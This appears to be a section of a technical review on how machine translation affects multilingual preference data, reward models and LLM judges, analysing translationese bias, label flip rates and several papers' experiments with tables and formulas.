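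The comparison covers three kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, trained separately from the policy. An implicit reward model is a model trained with DPO, which scores answers by β log(π/π₀). The third kind scores a response by the probability that a language model outputs "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. As a control, GPT-4.1 also reworded the English answers, changing as many words as possible while keeping the meaning. The last column applies the formula to the French results.

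| Reward model | English | Reworded English | French | Spanish | Flip rate needed to explain the French loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 75.2% | 68.7% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 21% |
| Yes/no | 71.4% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 13% |
| Implicit | 64.6% | 57.9% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 10% |

All three kinds of reward model judged the same French answers, so these flip rates can't all be right. The higher rates must include errors from models that performed poorly in French. If the implicit model was no more accurate in French than in English, the true rate is probably no higher than about 10%. This limit is rough because the implicit model's 3-point drop on 200 pairs is only six pairs. Razin and colleagues don't report checking the translations.

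Rewording alone lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points, more than half of its drop in French, and it hurt the implicit model's accuracy more than either translation did. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the reworded answers and found that 39 kept their meaning. GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of all 400 as possibly wrong. Some preference labels may still have flipped, because UltraFeedback's ratings could partly reflect style. But reward models clearly lose accuracy on unfamiliar wording, even when the language stays the same.

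In a simpler experiment, the same team trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", which left the preference labels correct. The explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit models' accuracy fell from 100% to about 2%. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests this happens because raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

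### Translating answers before scoring them

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found a larger effect when they translated in the other direction. To train a model in Spanish, Russian, German and French using English preferences, they started with a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback in English. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, and they scored the answers with its implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

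Yang and colleagues tried three ways of scoring answers. The cross-lingual method pairs the untranslated answer with the English prompt and an instruction to reply in the target language. The multilingual method keeps the prompt and the answer in the target language. The translate-to-English method uses the English prompt and has a language model translate the answer into English first. All three subtract a length penalty.

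To check the scores, they took 100 pairs per language and asked GPT-4o which answer was better. They ran the same check on a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The table shows how often each method agreed with GPT-4o. The first three methods have the same agreement rate in English because there is nothing to translate.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
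|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Multilingual | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Translate to English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Chatbot Arena reward model | 65% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

Outside English, the translate-to-English method agreed with GPT-4o on about 47% of the 400 pairs, no better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation distorts an answer's meaning and context, so the reward model scores something different from what the policy generated.

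Their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that the better answer is still better in English but the reward model fails to recognise it. Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording, and translation replaces all of the wording. Asking GPT-4o to compare the translated answers as well would have separated the two explanations. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, GPT-4's ratings suggested that a model's translations of its own answers mostly kept their ranking.

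The choice of test pairs also favoured the cross-lingual method. Each pair contained the two answers that this method had scored furthest apart, but another method might have scored them almost the same. Random pairs would have been fairer. The bias matters most for the comparison with the Chatbot Arena model. Yang and colleagues report that their method beat it, 66% to 63% on average, but the lead shrinks slightly without English and disappears in Spanish. With 100 pairs per language, each figure has a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the two methods may be about equally good.

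Poor scores did hurt training. Yang and colleagues trained the model for one round with each method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. Averaged over the four languages other than English, the win rate started at 11.0%. It rose to 15.5% with cross-lingual scoring and 12.5% with multilingual scoring, but fell to 7.3% with translation into English. A second round of cross-lingual scoring and training brought further gains, and the method also raised win rates in Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

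This experiment can't give a flip rate for datasets such as Lee and colleagues' translations of UltraFeedback or the Hebrew pairs in Dicta-LM. Those datasets were translated from English, and most of their labels come from people or models that read the English originals. Yang and colleagues' method translates before labeling, so a reward model that handles translated wording poorly can produce a bad label even if the translation is faithful.

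### An experiment to measure the flip rate

People sometimes change a label when they read the original instead of a translation. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a lead annotator marked praise and criticism in chatbot answers that Gemini 3.5 Flash had translated into English. Native speakers then corrected the labels while reading the originals. Both German annotators rejected some labels of praise, for example where the translation had "vivid" for *bildhafte* and "practical" for *praxisnah*. These labels apply to phrases, though, and a reader could reject one without changing which answer they prefer.

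To measure the flip rate for preference pairs, researchers would need readers in both languages. They could machine-translate a random sample of prompts and answers from a dataset that developers actually translate, such as UltraFeedback. English speakers would label the originals, and native speakers of the other language would label the translations. Both groups would see the answers in random order, without the existing labels. The English group would supply the value of a that M-RewardBench lacks.

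If English speakers agree with 75% of the original labels and Korean speakers agree with 70% after translation, the formula gives a flip rate of 10%. With one reader per pair in each group, estimating that rate to within 3 points would take about 5,600 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be more than 20 points, so the small checks that researchers have run so far could easily miss a flip rate of 10%. A well-funded project could realistically collect a few thousand labels per language, which is far fewer than the French government's comparison site has collected.

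A third group could read professional translations of the same pairs. If this group shared the English readers' preference on pairs where readers of the machine translation had reversed it, the machine translator probably caused the reversal. If this group reversed it too, the answer may have lost something that no translator could keep, or Korean readers may want something different. Bilingual readers could help separate those two possibilities by labelling both versions several weeks apart. Having several English readers label each pair would also show how closely they were divided, and so whether flips are concentrated in close pairs.

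## What does a model learn when only one of the two answers was translated?

When both answers in a pair are translated, both contain translationese, so it gives a model little help in predicting which answer was preferred. When only one is translated, that answer usually contains much more translationese than the other. If the translated answer nearly always loses, a model can get most pairs right by spotting translation, even if it can't recognise a helpful answer.

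Two teams have trained chat models on pairs in which only one answer was translated. Both reported better models, though they labelled the pairs in opposite ways. One team used a reward model, which labelled the translated answer as rejected 91% of the time. The other team always labelled the translated answer as chosen, except in English.

### How translation becomes a cue

Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer has two parts, r = q + wt. Here q is the model's estimate of the answer's quality, t is 1 for a translated answer and 0 for a direct one, and w is a weight that the model learns. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then

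r⁺ − r⁻ = (q⁺ − q⁻) + w(t⁺ − t⁻)

In a fully translated pair, both values of t are 1, so the last term is zero and the pair has no effect on w. In a half-translated pair, t⁺ − t⁻ is either 1 or −1, so training pushes w up or down.

The 91% figure comes from Dang and colleagues, whose translated answers came from Cohere's Command model and whose direct answers came from the stronger Command R+. A reward model that used only which answer was translated would be right on 91% of these pairs. The reward gap that best fits them is log(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3. Giving both answers the same reward produces an average loss of 0.69, and using origin alone cuts it to 0.30, so over half of the loss can disappear before the model has learned anything about what makes an answer helpful.

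DPO can learn the same cue without a separate reward model. When both answers are translated, each update both raises and lowers the probability of the phrasing they share, but if only the rejected answer is a translation, nothing offsets the decrease.

The direct answer has some English influence too, as Guo, Conia and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (2024). They counted grammatical patterns in 40,000 three-word sequences from each kind of text. The pattern in "he was named", a pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, appeared 175 times in human-written English, 10 times in human-written Chinese, and 56 times in Chinese that Llama 3.1 wrote directly. The two answers in a half-translated pair therefore differ in how much English influence they show, and the cue will be weaker if the direct answer comes from a model whose writing is strongly influenced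 by English.

### Rejecting the translated answer

Dang and colleagues wanted the policy to learn this cue, and they describe their ranking as a proxy label for translation. The policy was Aya 23 8B, an open Cohere model that covers 23 languages and had not yet had preference training.

They trained the policy in two ways. DPO used the half-translated pairs. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is an on-policy method, so the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, the reward model scored both, and training made the higher-scoring answer more likely. RLOO used the same prompts and reward model as the DPO runs but not the half-translated pairs, so only the DPO results can show the effect of training on those pairs.

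GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya on 200 prompts per language. The table gives the average share of wins and losses over the 23 languages. The rest were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement.

| Training prompts | DPO wins / losses | RLOO wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
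| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

The English pairs contain no translated answers. Replacing most of them with pairs in 22 other languages, in which only one answer was translated, raised the DPO-trained model's lead over the original model from 2.7 points to 9.9, so the half-translated pairs were useful training data.

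RLOO did better than DPO in every row, but translated answers don't obviously explain why. With English prompts alone, where DPO had no translated answers, RLOO's lead over the original model was 4.8 points larger than DPO's. The difference was 13.9 points with five languages, but only 6.1 and 5.2 points in the two rows with 23. If half-translated pairs were holding DPO back, the difference should have been large in all three multilingual rows.

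Command's weaker answers probably account for part of the 91% rejection rate. Dang and colleagues could have estimated the size of this effect from the English pairs, where neither answer was translated, but they don't report how often Command lost there. If it lost 80% of the time, that would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.4, and only 0.9 of the 2.3 gap would be left to attribute to translation.

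Some of the remainder would come from translation errors. The team translated the prompts with NLLB 3.3B, the open system that did worse than Google Translate in M-RewardBench, and presumably used it for the answers too. If the translation drops a step from a recipe, any sensible reader will mark the answer down. That label is correct, but it has little to do with whether the Turkish or Hindi sounds natural.

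The reward model's own bias for or against translated phrasing also matters. It could have rejected translations because of their phrasing, or it could have favoured the phrasing and rejected them for other reasons. The second possibility is realistic, because all the models that Kunz and colleagues tested tended to favour machine-translated Swedish over a human translation.

Dang and colleagues checked their reward model against GPT-4 Turbo on answers from the same two Cohere models. The two agreed on 87.3% of comparisons, averaged over the 23 languages. This offers limited reassurance, because if each of them picked Command R+ in 91% of cases for unrelated reasons, they would still agree about 84% of the time. The paper doesn't give the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo picked Command R+.

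A cleaner experiment would use one model for both answers. Command R+ could answer in English and have that answer translated, then answer the same prompt directly in the target language.

### Choosing the translated answer

*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (LIDR) reports a similar experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, but its results suggest the opposite. Llama 3 was much better in English than in most other languages. The researchers reasoned that its English answer would still be the better one after translation, so they could label the pairs without anyone comparing the answers.

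The preference data came from 1,000 English prompts and their translations into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Llama 3 answered every version, then translated its English answer into each of the other languages. In a German pair, the answer translated from English was chosen and the direct German answer was rejected. The labels were reversed in English, where the direct answer was chosen over a translation of the model's answer in one of the other languages.

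The team checked the assumption by having GPT-4 score answers to 100 prompts on a scale of 0 to 10 and compare 100 pairs of answers per language. These checks included Italian and Japanese, which were not in the training data.

| Language | Direct answer | Translated from English | GPT-4 agreed with the assumed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
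| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

The very low scores arose because Llama 3 often answered in the wrong language, and GPT-4's scoring instructions listed using the right language first. Translation fixes this problem completely. In German, for example, an average of 4.7 could mean that half the direct answers were in the wrong language and scored 0, while the rest scored 9.4. That would also help explain why the translated answers won only 70% of comparisons despite an average score nearly twice as high.

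GPT-4 agreed with 57% of the Spanish labels, so by its judgment the other 43% were wrong, unless some of those comparisons were ties. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the Spanish labels may have been no better than chance. GPT-4's mistakes would make the labels look worse than they are. If it picks the better answer 80% of the time, 57% agreement implies about 62% of the labels were right.

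If the label errors were random, Im and Li's rule would require about 51 times as many pairs as clean labels at an error rate of 43%, and about three times as many at the 21% rate in Japanese. They aren't random, because outside English the label always matches the answer's origin, so a model that only detects translation would fit every label there. In Dang and colleagues' data, the translated answer won in 9% of pairs, which keeps the best-fitting gap for origin alone at or below 2.3. LIDR's data has no such exceptions, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the short training run, at one epoch per round, limits the gap.

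DPO also does not account for how much better the chosen answer is, a limitation *CAPO* discusses. A Spanish pair with two equally good answers therefore gets the same kind of label as a Russian pair whose rejected answer is in the wrong language.

A preference for text that resembles English would fit both the English and the non-English pairs, whereas a simple preference for translation wouldn't fit the English pairs, where the translated answer loses. A German translation of an English answer tends to keep some English constructions, and it beats the direct German answer. In English, the direct answer beats a translation that may have German or Russian constructions. The labels also fit the preference the researchers intended, which is for content that the model first produced in English, so we can't tell from the labels alone which preference the policy learned.

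LIDR's loss makes the policy imitate the translated answers as well as prefer them. It adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the length of the chosen answer. Even if the preference part of the loss taught the policy nothing about phrasing, this term would raise the probability of the translation's exact words.

### Where LIDR's gains came from

The researchers ran two rounds of training and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts per language. They also trained a version with ordinary SFT on the model's translations of its English answers, without any rejected answers. These are the win rates:

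| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.9% | 18.1% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| SFT on translated answers | 21.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| LIDR, two rounds | 34.1% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.0% | 20.3% |

Outside English, SFT alone produced about three quarters of LIDR's average gain, and in German it did slightly better than LIDR. Most of the improvement in these languages therefore didn't require comparing a translated answer with a direct one. The policy could improve by copying translated answers that were more helpful, or just in the right language. In English, SFT made performance worse, while LIDR raised it by 9 points using pairs in which the translated answer was rejected.

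LIDR's gains can't come entirely from getting the model to answer in the right language. Qwen2-7B-Instruct seldom answers in the wrong language, yet LIDR raised its average win rate in the four languages from 13.9% to 18.6%, compared with 16.9% for SFT.

The best evidence that useful content survives translation comes from school mathematics problems. The team used only prompts that the model had solved correctly in English. Average accuracy across the five training languages rose by 11.6 percentage points, and accuracy in German rose from 46.8% to 57.0%. A judge's preference for translated phrasing can't explain that gain, because the answers were scored on correctness. Filtering the English answers probably helped. *CM-Align* (2025), which also builds multilingual pairs around English reference answers, found that more accurate references gave more accurate pairs in mathematics.

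Spanish, where GPT-4 agreed least often with the labels, is the least convincing case. Yang and colleagues' later paper on cross-lingual rewards reports LIDR's length-corrected win rates. The Spanish rate fell from 17.5% before training to 15.9% after two rounds, while the rate rose from 6.4% to 13.5% in Russian, from 7.7% to 12.2% in German and from 13.6% to 15.2% in French.

The cross-lingual method, which trains on two direct answers, reached 23.2% in Spanish from the same starting model. But it also labels its pairs by score, so its advantage could come from better labels as easily as from the absence of translated text.

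### Is the translationese bias a problem for LIDR?

The LIDR team considered whether their method benefits from translationese. Most multilingual benchmarks are machine translations of English ones, and their training answers were translations too, so a policy might do well by matching the style of the test. They give two reasons to doubt this. Llama 3 translated the training answers while other systems translated the benchmarks, so the two sets of text should have different features. Language models also translate fluently enough to leave much less translationese than older systems do.

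Some marks of translation differ a lot between translators, but others can be shared. Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier on human translations, and it could also detect translations by language models. This weakens the first reply, which depends on the marks differing a lot.

The second reply is more plausible for a strong translator than for an 8-billion-parameter model that often answers German questions in the wrong language. The paper lists as a limitation that the translated answers may contain artefacts that reduce their quality. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues include LIDR among methods that "can introduce artifacts and distort preference signals".

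Both replies are also about whether the benchmark scores are inflated. A policy could get its scores by giving more helpful answers and still write less natural German than before.

### How opposite labels can both raise win rates

In both datasets, the chosen answer usually came from the better source. For Dang and colleagues, that was Command R+ rather than Command, and for LIDR, it was Llama 3 answering in English rather than in German. Training towards the better source improves the content of the policy's answers, whichever answer was translated. But training on Dang and colleagues' pairs may make Aya more fluent by moving it away from translated phrasing, while training on LIDR's pairs may make Llama 3 less fluent by moving it towards such phrasing.

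A win rate combines the two effects into one number. Suppose training improves the content of a policy's answers by 1.0 point but lowers their fluency by 0.3 points. A judge that gives fluency a fifth as much weight as content will measure a gain of 0.94, so the trained policy will beat its old version 72% of the time. Another policy could get the same 72% by improving its content by 0.94 points with no loss of fluency. A reader who weighs content and fluency equally would prefer the second policy. If the judge favors translated phrasing, the first policy will have the higher win rate.

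The judging instructions made this problem worse. In LIDR's head-to-head tests, GPT-4 had to look for an answer in the right language that was helpful, relevant, detailed and accurate. The instructions did not mention natural phrasing. Those for the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo mentioned quality and relevance.

Translated test prompts hide other differences. A policy may repeat a prompt's stiff wording in its answer, which makes fluent and disfluent policies harder to tell apart. The prompts also cover what English speakers asked about. Dang and colleagues' test set deliberately excludes questions with cultural or geographic references, so it would rarely show whether a model can write a suitably polite letter to a landlord in Ankara. Professional editors corrected the prompts in five of the test set's languages, but the questions were still originally written in English.

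Neither paper reports native speakers' judgments of how natural the policies' answers sounded before and after training. An automatic fluency scorer, such as the one Samuel and colleagues used for Norwegian, would have been a cheaper check. To isolate the effect of the labels, a team could train two copies of one model on half-translated pairs whose answers are equally helpful, reversing the labels for one copy. Any difference in fluency between the two copies would come from the choice of label.

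### Using the cue on purpose

Developers of translation systems deliberately train models to prefer human work to raw machine output. The two texts in each training pair translate the same sentence, so they differ much less in content than two chatbot answers do.

In *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used passages from books in English and Chinese to train a reward model to prefer a professional translator's version to one from their own system. They then used the reward model to train that system. In one example, the original system translated "a piece of cake" into Chinese with a phrase meaning "as simple as eating cake", while the trained system used a Chinese idiom about a small dish of food. Human judges also preferred the trained system overall. In one translation direction, it won 56% of comparisons and lost 26% on one test set, and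 won 38% and lost 32% on another.

The reward model had to be good at Chinese to learn the difference. When training started from the original Llama 2, which was trained on much less Chinese text, human judges preferred the system without preference training.

The assumption that the human translation is better also failed on some material. On United Nations documents, the human translation scored higher than the machine's on an automatic quality metric in only 50% of French cases and 54% of Spanish cases. Labels that always favoured the human translation would have been close to random, much like LIDR's Spanish labels. Xu and colleagues discarded the closest pairs and relabelled the rest using the metric, but GPT-4 still preferred the output of the French system that had no preference training, by 51% to 43% on one test set.

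Other translation projects have had the same problem. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) labelled translations by quality instead of origin, and most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, while a significant share of the human translations were rejected. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) compared human references, GPT-4's translations and the base model's own output as the chosen text, and the scores varied depending on which was used.

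Post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by a human editor, are a safer source of labels because the edited version should be better and most of the wording stays the same. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 7,000 English–German examples and 9,290 English–Russian ones to find out whether the rejected, uncorrected translation is useful for training. Developers usually discard it and train on the corrected version alone.

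In German, SFT on the edited translations also raised the probability of the unedited machine translations, which the model had never trained on. The two versions share so many words that the model can hardly learn one without the other. The table shows how often the model gave the edited version a higher average log-probability per token than the unedited one on German test data.

| Training | Edited version more probable |
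|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| SFT | 61.7% |
| Preference training (IPO) | 68.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% |

IPO, or identity preference optimization, is a relative of DPO that suits labels with no exceptions. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula, IPO minimises

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The loss is smallest when the gap h reaches a fixed target, and it rises if h grows further. Berger and colleagues chose this loss because the editor's version is always the preferred one in their data. The same reasoning applies to LIDR's pairs, where DPO puts no limit on the gap between a translated answer and a direct one.

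Combining SFT with preference training also gave the best translation scores, although the gains over SFT alone were small and were measured with automatic metrics. *Tower+* (2025), a more recent translation model, also uses professional linguists' post-edits as preference data.

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to a chatbot. Their chosen texts were answers and essays from datasets originally written in Chinese. To make the rejected texts, they had a language model translate each chosen text into English and back. They kept a pair only if the two versions overlapped enough to have similar content but not so much that the style was the same. This removes most of the difference in helpfulness that complicates the results from Dang and colleagues and from LIDR.

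The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B with DPO and measured how far the models' Chinese was from human Chinese in word frequencies and in sentence structure. On question answering, Llama 3.1's structural distance fell from 12.2 to 9.4 when it had generated the rejected texts itself, and to 9.8 when Qwen2 had generated them. Its word-frequency distance hardly changed. The effects on essays were generally smaller, and in one of the four settings the word-frequency distance rose slightly. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test stayed the same or rose a little, so the more natural Chinese did not come from a loss of capability.

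These results show that DPO can teach a model to avoid a style when the two answers have nearly the same content. However, the models may mostly have learned to avoid machine-written Chinese in general, not just translationese, because Guo and colleagues found that rejecting back-translations worked only slightly better than rejecting paraphrases. They also tried to check their measures against human ratings, but annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single answers.

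The method also needs enough answers originally written in the language. Guo and colleagues found a few suitable datasets in Chinese. In French, the best candidate dataset had 958 examples left after they removed short answers, too few to repeat the experiment.

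## Do learned judges favour translated text over text written by people?

Back-translation, which Guo and colleagues used to make rejected answers, can also test whether judges favour translated text. A text and its back-translation have nearly the same content, so a judge that scores the back-translation higher is probably responding to its wording.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a back-translation test in 30 languages. In every language listed in its language-by-language tables, LLM judges chose the human text more often than the machine-translated text, but the margin was much smaller in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. The paper concludes that judges systematically favour machine-translated text over human writing, above all in languages with little training data, which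 is a stronger claim than these tables support.

### How the test works

The main dataset was Belebele, which has the same reading passages and multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. Zhang and colleagues sorted languages into three tiers by how much data exists for them and picked ten from each. The high-resource tier includes Japanese and Finnish, the middle tier includes Hebrew and Kazakh, and the low-resource tier includes Amharic and Guarani. For each language, they took 200 items and back-translated the human text with NLLB 3.3B, the open translation model that Gureja and colleagues also used. The two versions could differ in length by at most 5%, so a judge's preference for long answers would have little effect.

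The judge read a request for a reading test on any topic, then chose between the human version and the back-translated one. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first or last. The team counted only the pairs in which the judge chose the same text both times. Bias severity is the machine version's share of those consistent verdicts:

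S = M / (M + H)

Here M is the number of pairs in which the judge chose the machine version in both orders, and H is the number in which it chose the human version in both.

For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues report minimal bias in high-resource languages and much higher severity in low-resource ones. Severity (S) is the machine version's share of consistent verdicts, where the judge picks the same version twice. A judge choosing at random would pick the machine version twice in a quarter of pairs and the human version twice in another quarter, so a neutral score is 0.5, not zero. A severity of 0.25 means that the human text won three quarters of the consistent verdicts. Zero is the right score only if the human text is always better.

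The team ran the test in two forms. In the first, both texts are correct and mean the same thing. In the second, the machine-translated text also contains a mistake, such as an answer key giving "first class" where the right answer is "discounts". The detailed results are for the second form. The table shows average severity for a judge built on Qwen3, an open model, before any training as a judge, after ordinary SFT, and after training with DIBJudge, the team's proposed fix. Aya contains answers to open-ended requests, and XL-Sum contains news summaries.

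| Dataset | Tier | No judge training | SFT | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | High | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| Belebele | Middle | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| Belebele | Low | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Aya | High | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Aya | Middle | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Aya | Low | 0.272 | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| XL-Sum | High | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| XL-Sum | Middle | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.012 |
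| XL-Sum | Low | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.069 |

The highest figure for any single language is 0.472, for Yoruba on Aya. This is a bad result, because the machine version contained a mistake and should have lost every time, but it is also close to the 0.5 expected from random choice.

### Bias or guesswork?

A judge that reads Yoruba poorly will have to guess more often, and guessing alone raises the severity. Suppose a judge recognises the human text as better in a share k of pairs and guesses at random in the rest. Then

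S = (1 − k) / (2(1 + k))

On Aya, the untrained judge's severity of 0.091 in high-resource languages would mean that it guessed on 31% of pairs. Its severity of 0.272 in low-resource languages would mean that it guessed on 70%. The whole increase could therefore come from poorer comprehension of low-resource languages, without any preference for translationese.

Not all guessing has this effect. If an unsure judge always picks the first answer, its two verdicts contradict each other and drop out of the count. The share of pairs that dropped out would help show how often the judge was unsure, but the tables give only the severity. Separately, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu tested five models as judges in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were often inconsistent from one language to another. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and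 1 is perfect.

A severity well above 0.5 would be much stronger evidence of bias, since random guessing is unlikely to produce it. No language in the table reaches that level.

### Is the human text really untranslated?

Outside English, Belebele's human-written text is a translation. Kunz and colleagues cite it as an example of a translated evaluation dataset, and an appendix by Zhang and colleagues describes the preferred text as either human-authored or a "high-quality translated reference". A Kazakh pair therefore compares a person's translation with a version of it that NLLB has translated out of Kazakh and back.

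The Belebele result therefore shows how judges choose between human and machine translation. It can't show how they would choose between a machine translation and text a Kazakh author wrote in Kazakh. If judges prefer text that stays close to English, they will also like the human translation to some extent, and the test will understate the bias. English is the exception, because its human text is the original. The untrained judge's severity in English was 0.072, one of the lowest figures on Belebele.

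Aya and XL-Sum should be better for this purpose, since speakers of each language wrote much of their text directly. The gap between high- and low-resource languages is also wider on both. However, in the examples that Zhang and colleagues print from these two datasets, the supposed machine version in the test with mistakes is the human text with a few words changed. For example, a summary about several countries halting imports of Brazilian meat after a scandal was altered to say that they relaxed their restrictions. A judge that picks the altered version has missed an error but hasn't shown a preference for translationese, because neither version was machine-translated. If the other pairs are like this, most of the table measures how well judges spot mistakes.

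The Chinese example without a mistake replaces the everyday words for "is" and "but" with the literary *nai* and *ran*. This makes the text less natural but closer to classical Chinese, which is an unlikely result of translation through English.

### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges mistake two features of translated text for quality. One is closeness to English inside the model. A language model represents a text as a list of numbers at each of its layers. The team averaged these lists over English texts to get an English centre for each layer, then measured how closely another text's representation points in the same direction:

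A(x) = average over layers of cos( h(x), c )

where h(x) is the text's representation at a layer and c is the English centre. They subtracted the machine version's score from the human version's, so a negative difference means that the machine version is closer to English.

The other feature is predictability. The team gave a model the English version of a text and measured how surprising it found each word x₁, x₂ and so on of the text in the other language:

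C(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P( xₜ | English version, earlier words )

where T is the number of words or parts of words. They divided the machine version's surprise by the human version's, so a ratio below 1 means that the machine version was easier to predict.

Machine versions won more often when they were closer to English than the human text was, and the winning ones tended to be more predictable. But the paper contradicts itself about closeness to English. The main text reports that the machine's win rate falls as the difference in closeness rises, while an appendix reports that the win rate rises with the difference. Under the paper's definition, the appendix result would mean that machine versions do better when the human text is closer to English.

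Even without that contradiction, the evidence is only correlational. Sentences that NLLB garbles are both worse and harder to predict than those it translates well, so an unbiased judge could favour predictable text just by choosing the better translation. To show that predictability causes the preference, researchers would need pairs that readers rate as equally good but that differ in predictability.

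DIBJudge tries to keep both features, closeness to English and predictability, out of the representation used for the verdict. During training, it splits the text's representation into two parts. One part learns to predict the two features, and the other produces the verdict. A penalty discourages the parts from carrying the same information, and the method also compresses the verdict part to keep only the information needed for the verdict. In the main comparison, severity was 0.247 after ordinary SFT, 0.168 with compression alone and 0.083 with the full method.

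Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text using only a judge's internal representation. It was 82.4% accurate with the ordinary fine-tuned judge and 50.3% accurate, about chance, with the verdict part of DIBJudge. So an ordinary judge's representation contains information about translation that the judge could use as a cue, though the test can't show how much the judge relies on it.

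DIBJudge helped least in low-resource languages, where the problem was worst. On Belebele, it cut the fine-tuned judge's severity by 84% in high-resource languages but by only 17% in low-resource ones, and the proportional cut was also smallest in low-resource languages on the other two datasets. This pattern would be expected if much of the remaining severity comes from the judge reading those languages poorly. DIBJudge also scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for an earlier judge built on the same model and training data. Both answers in that benchmark are translated, so a weaker preference for translated text is unlikely to explain the gain.

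### Swedish with and without the English source

Kunz and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having a native speaker write the better version. This speaker, a student with basic training in linguistics, described what was wrong with OPUS-MT's translation of each subtitle line and wrote an idiomatic alternative. For "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, OPUS-MT produced *stackars lilla sak*, where *sak* means an object. The student suggested *din stackare*, roughly "you poor thing". A second native speaker then compared GPT-5's translation of each line with the student's.

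For each of 16 language models, the researchers measured which version had the higher average log-probability per word, rather than asking the model for a verdict. They did this once with the Swedish alone and once with a request to translate the English line. The table shows how often three of the models scored the student's wording higher.

| Model | Over OPUS-MT, Swedish only | Over OPUS-MT, English shown | Over GPT-5, Swedish only | Over GPT-5, English shown |
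|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra Scandinavian training | 56.7% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 58.3% | 48.7% | 46.3% | 29.7% |

The 58.3% was the best result against OPUS-MT. With 600 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so Llama's 47.8% is indistinguishable from chance. That is still a poor result, because the student had picked lines where OPUS-MT's Swedish was noticeably unnatural.

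The models were better at rejecting translations with plain errors than translations with literal wording. Kunz and colleagues sorted the choices of three of the stronger models by type of error. When these models weren't shown the English, they preferred OPUS-MT's version in 19–32% of cases where it had left something out, but in 37–45% of cases where it was noticeably word-for-word. When they also saw the English line and the ten lines before it, the figure for word-for-word translations rose to 54–71%.

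Every model in the table shifted towards the machine version when shown the English original. This matters for developers who use an LLM judge to relabel translated pairs, because including the English original could make literal wording look better to the judge. The predictability measure that Zhang and colleagues used also favours literal wording, since it gives the model the English text, and a word-for-word translation is easier to predict from its source.

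Preferring GPT-5's wording is often reasonable, since the second speaker found its translation as good as the student's in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. The models did much better on a separate set of Swedish pairs of equal length, in which human annotators had agreed that the idiomatic version was clearly better. The Scandinavian-trained Llama favoured that version 81% of the time, and the original Llama 57%. Some of the weak results above may therefore come from pairs that were close in quality, or from differences in length that the averaging didn't fully remove.

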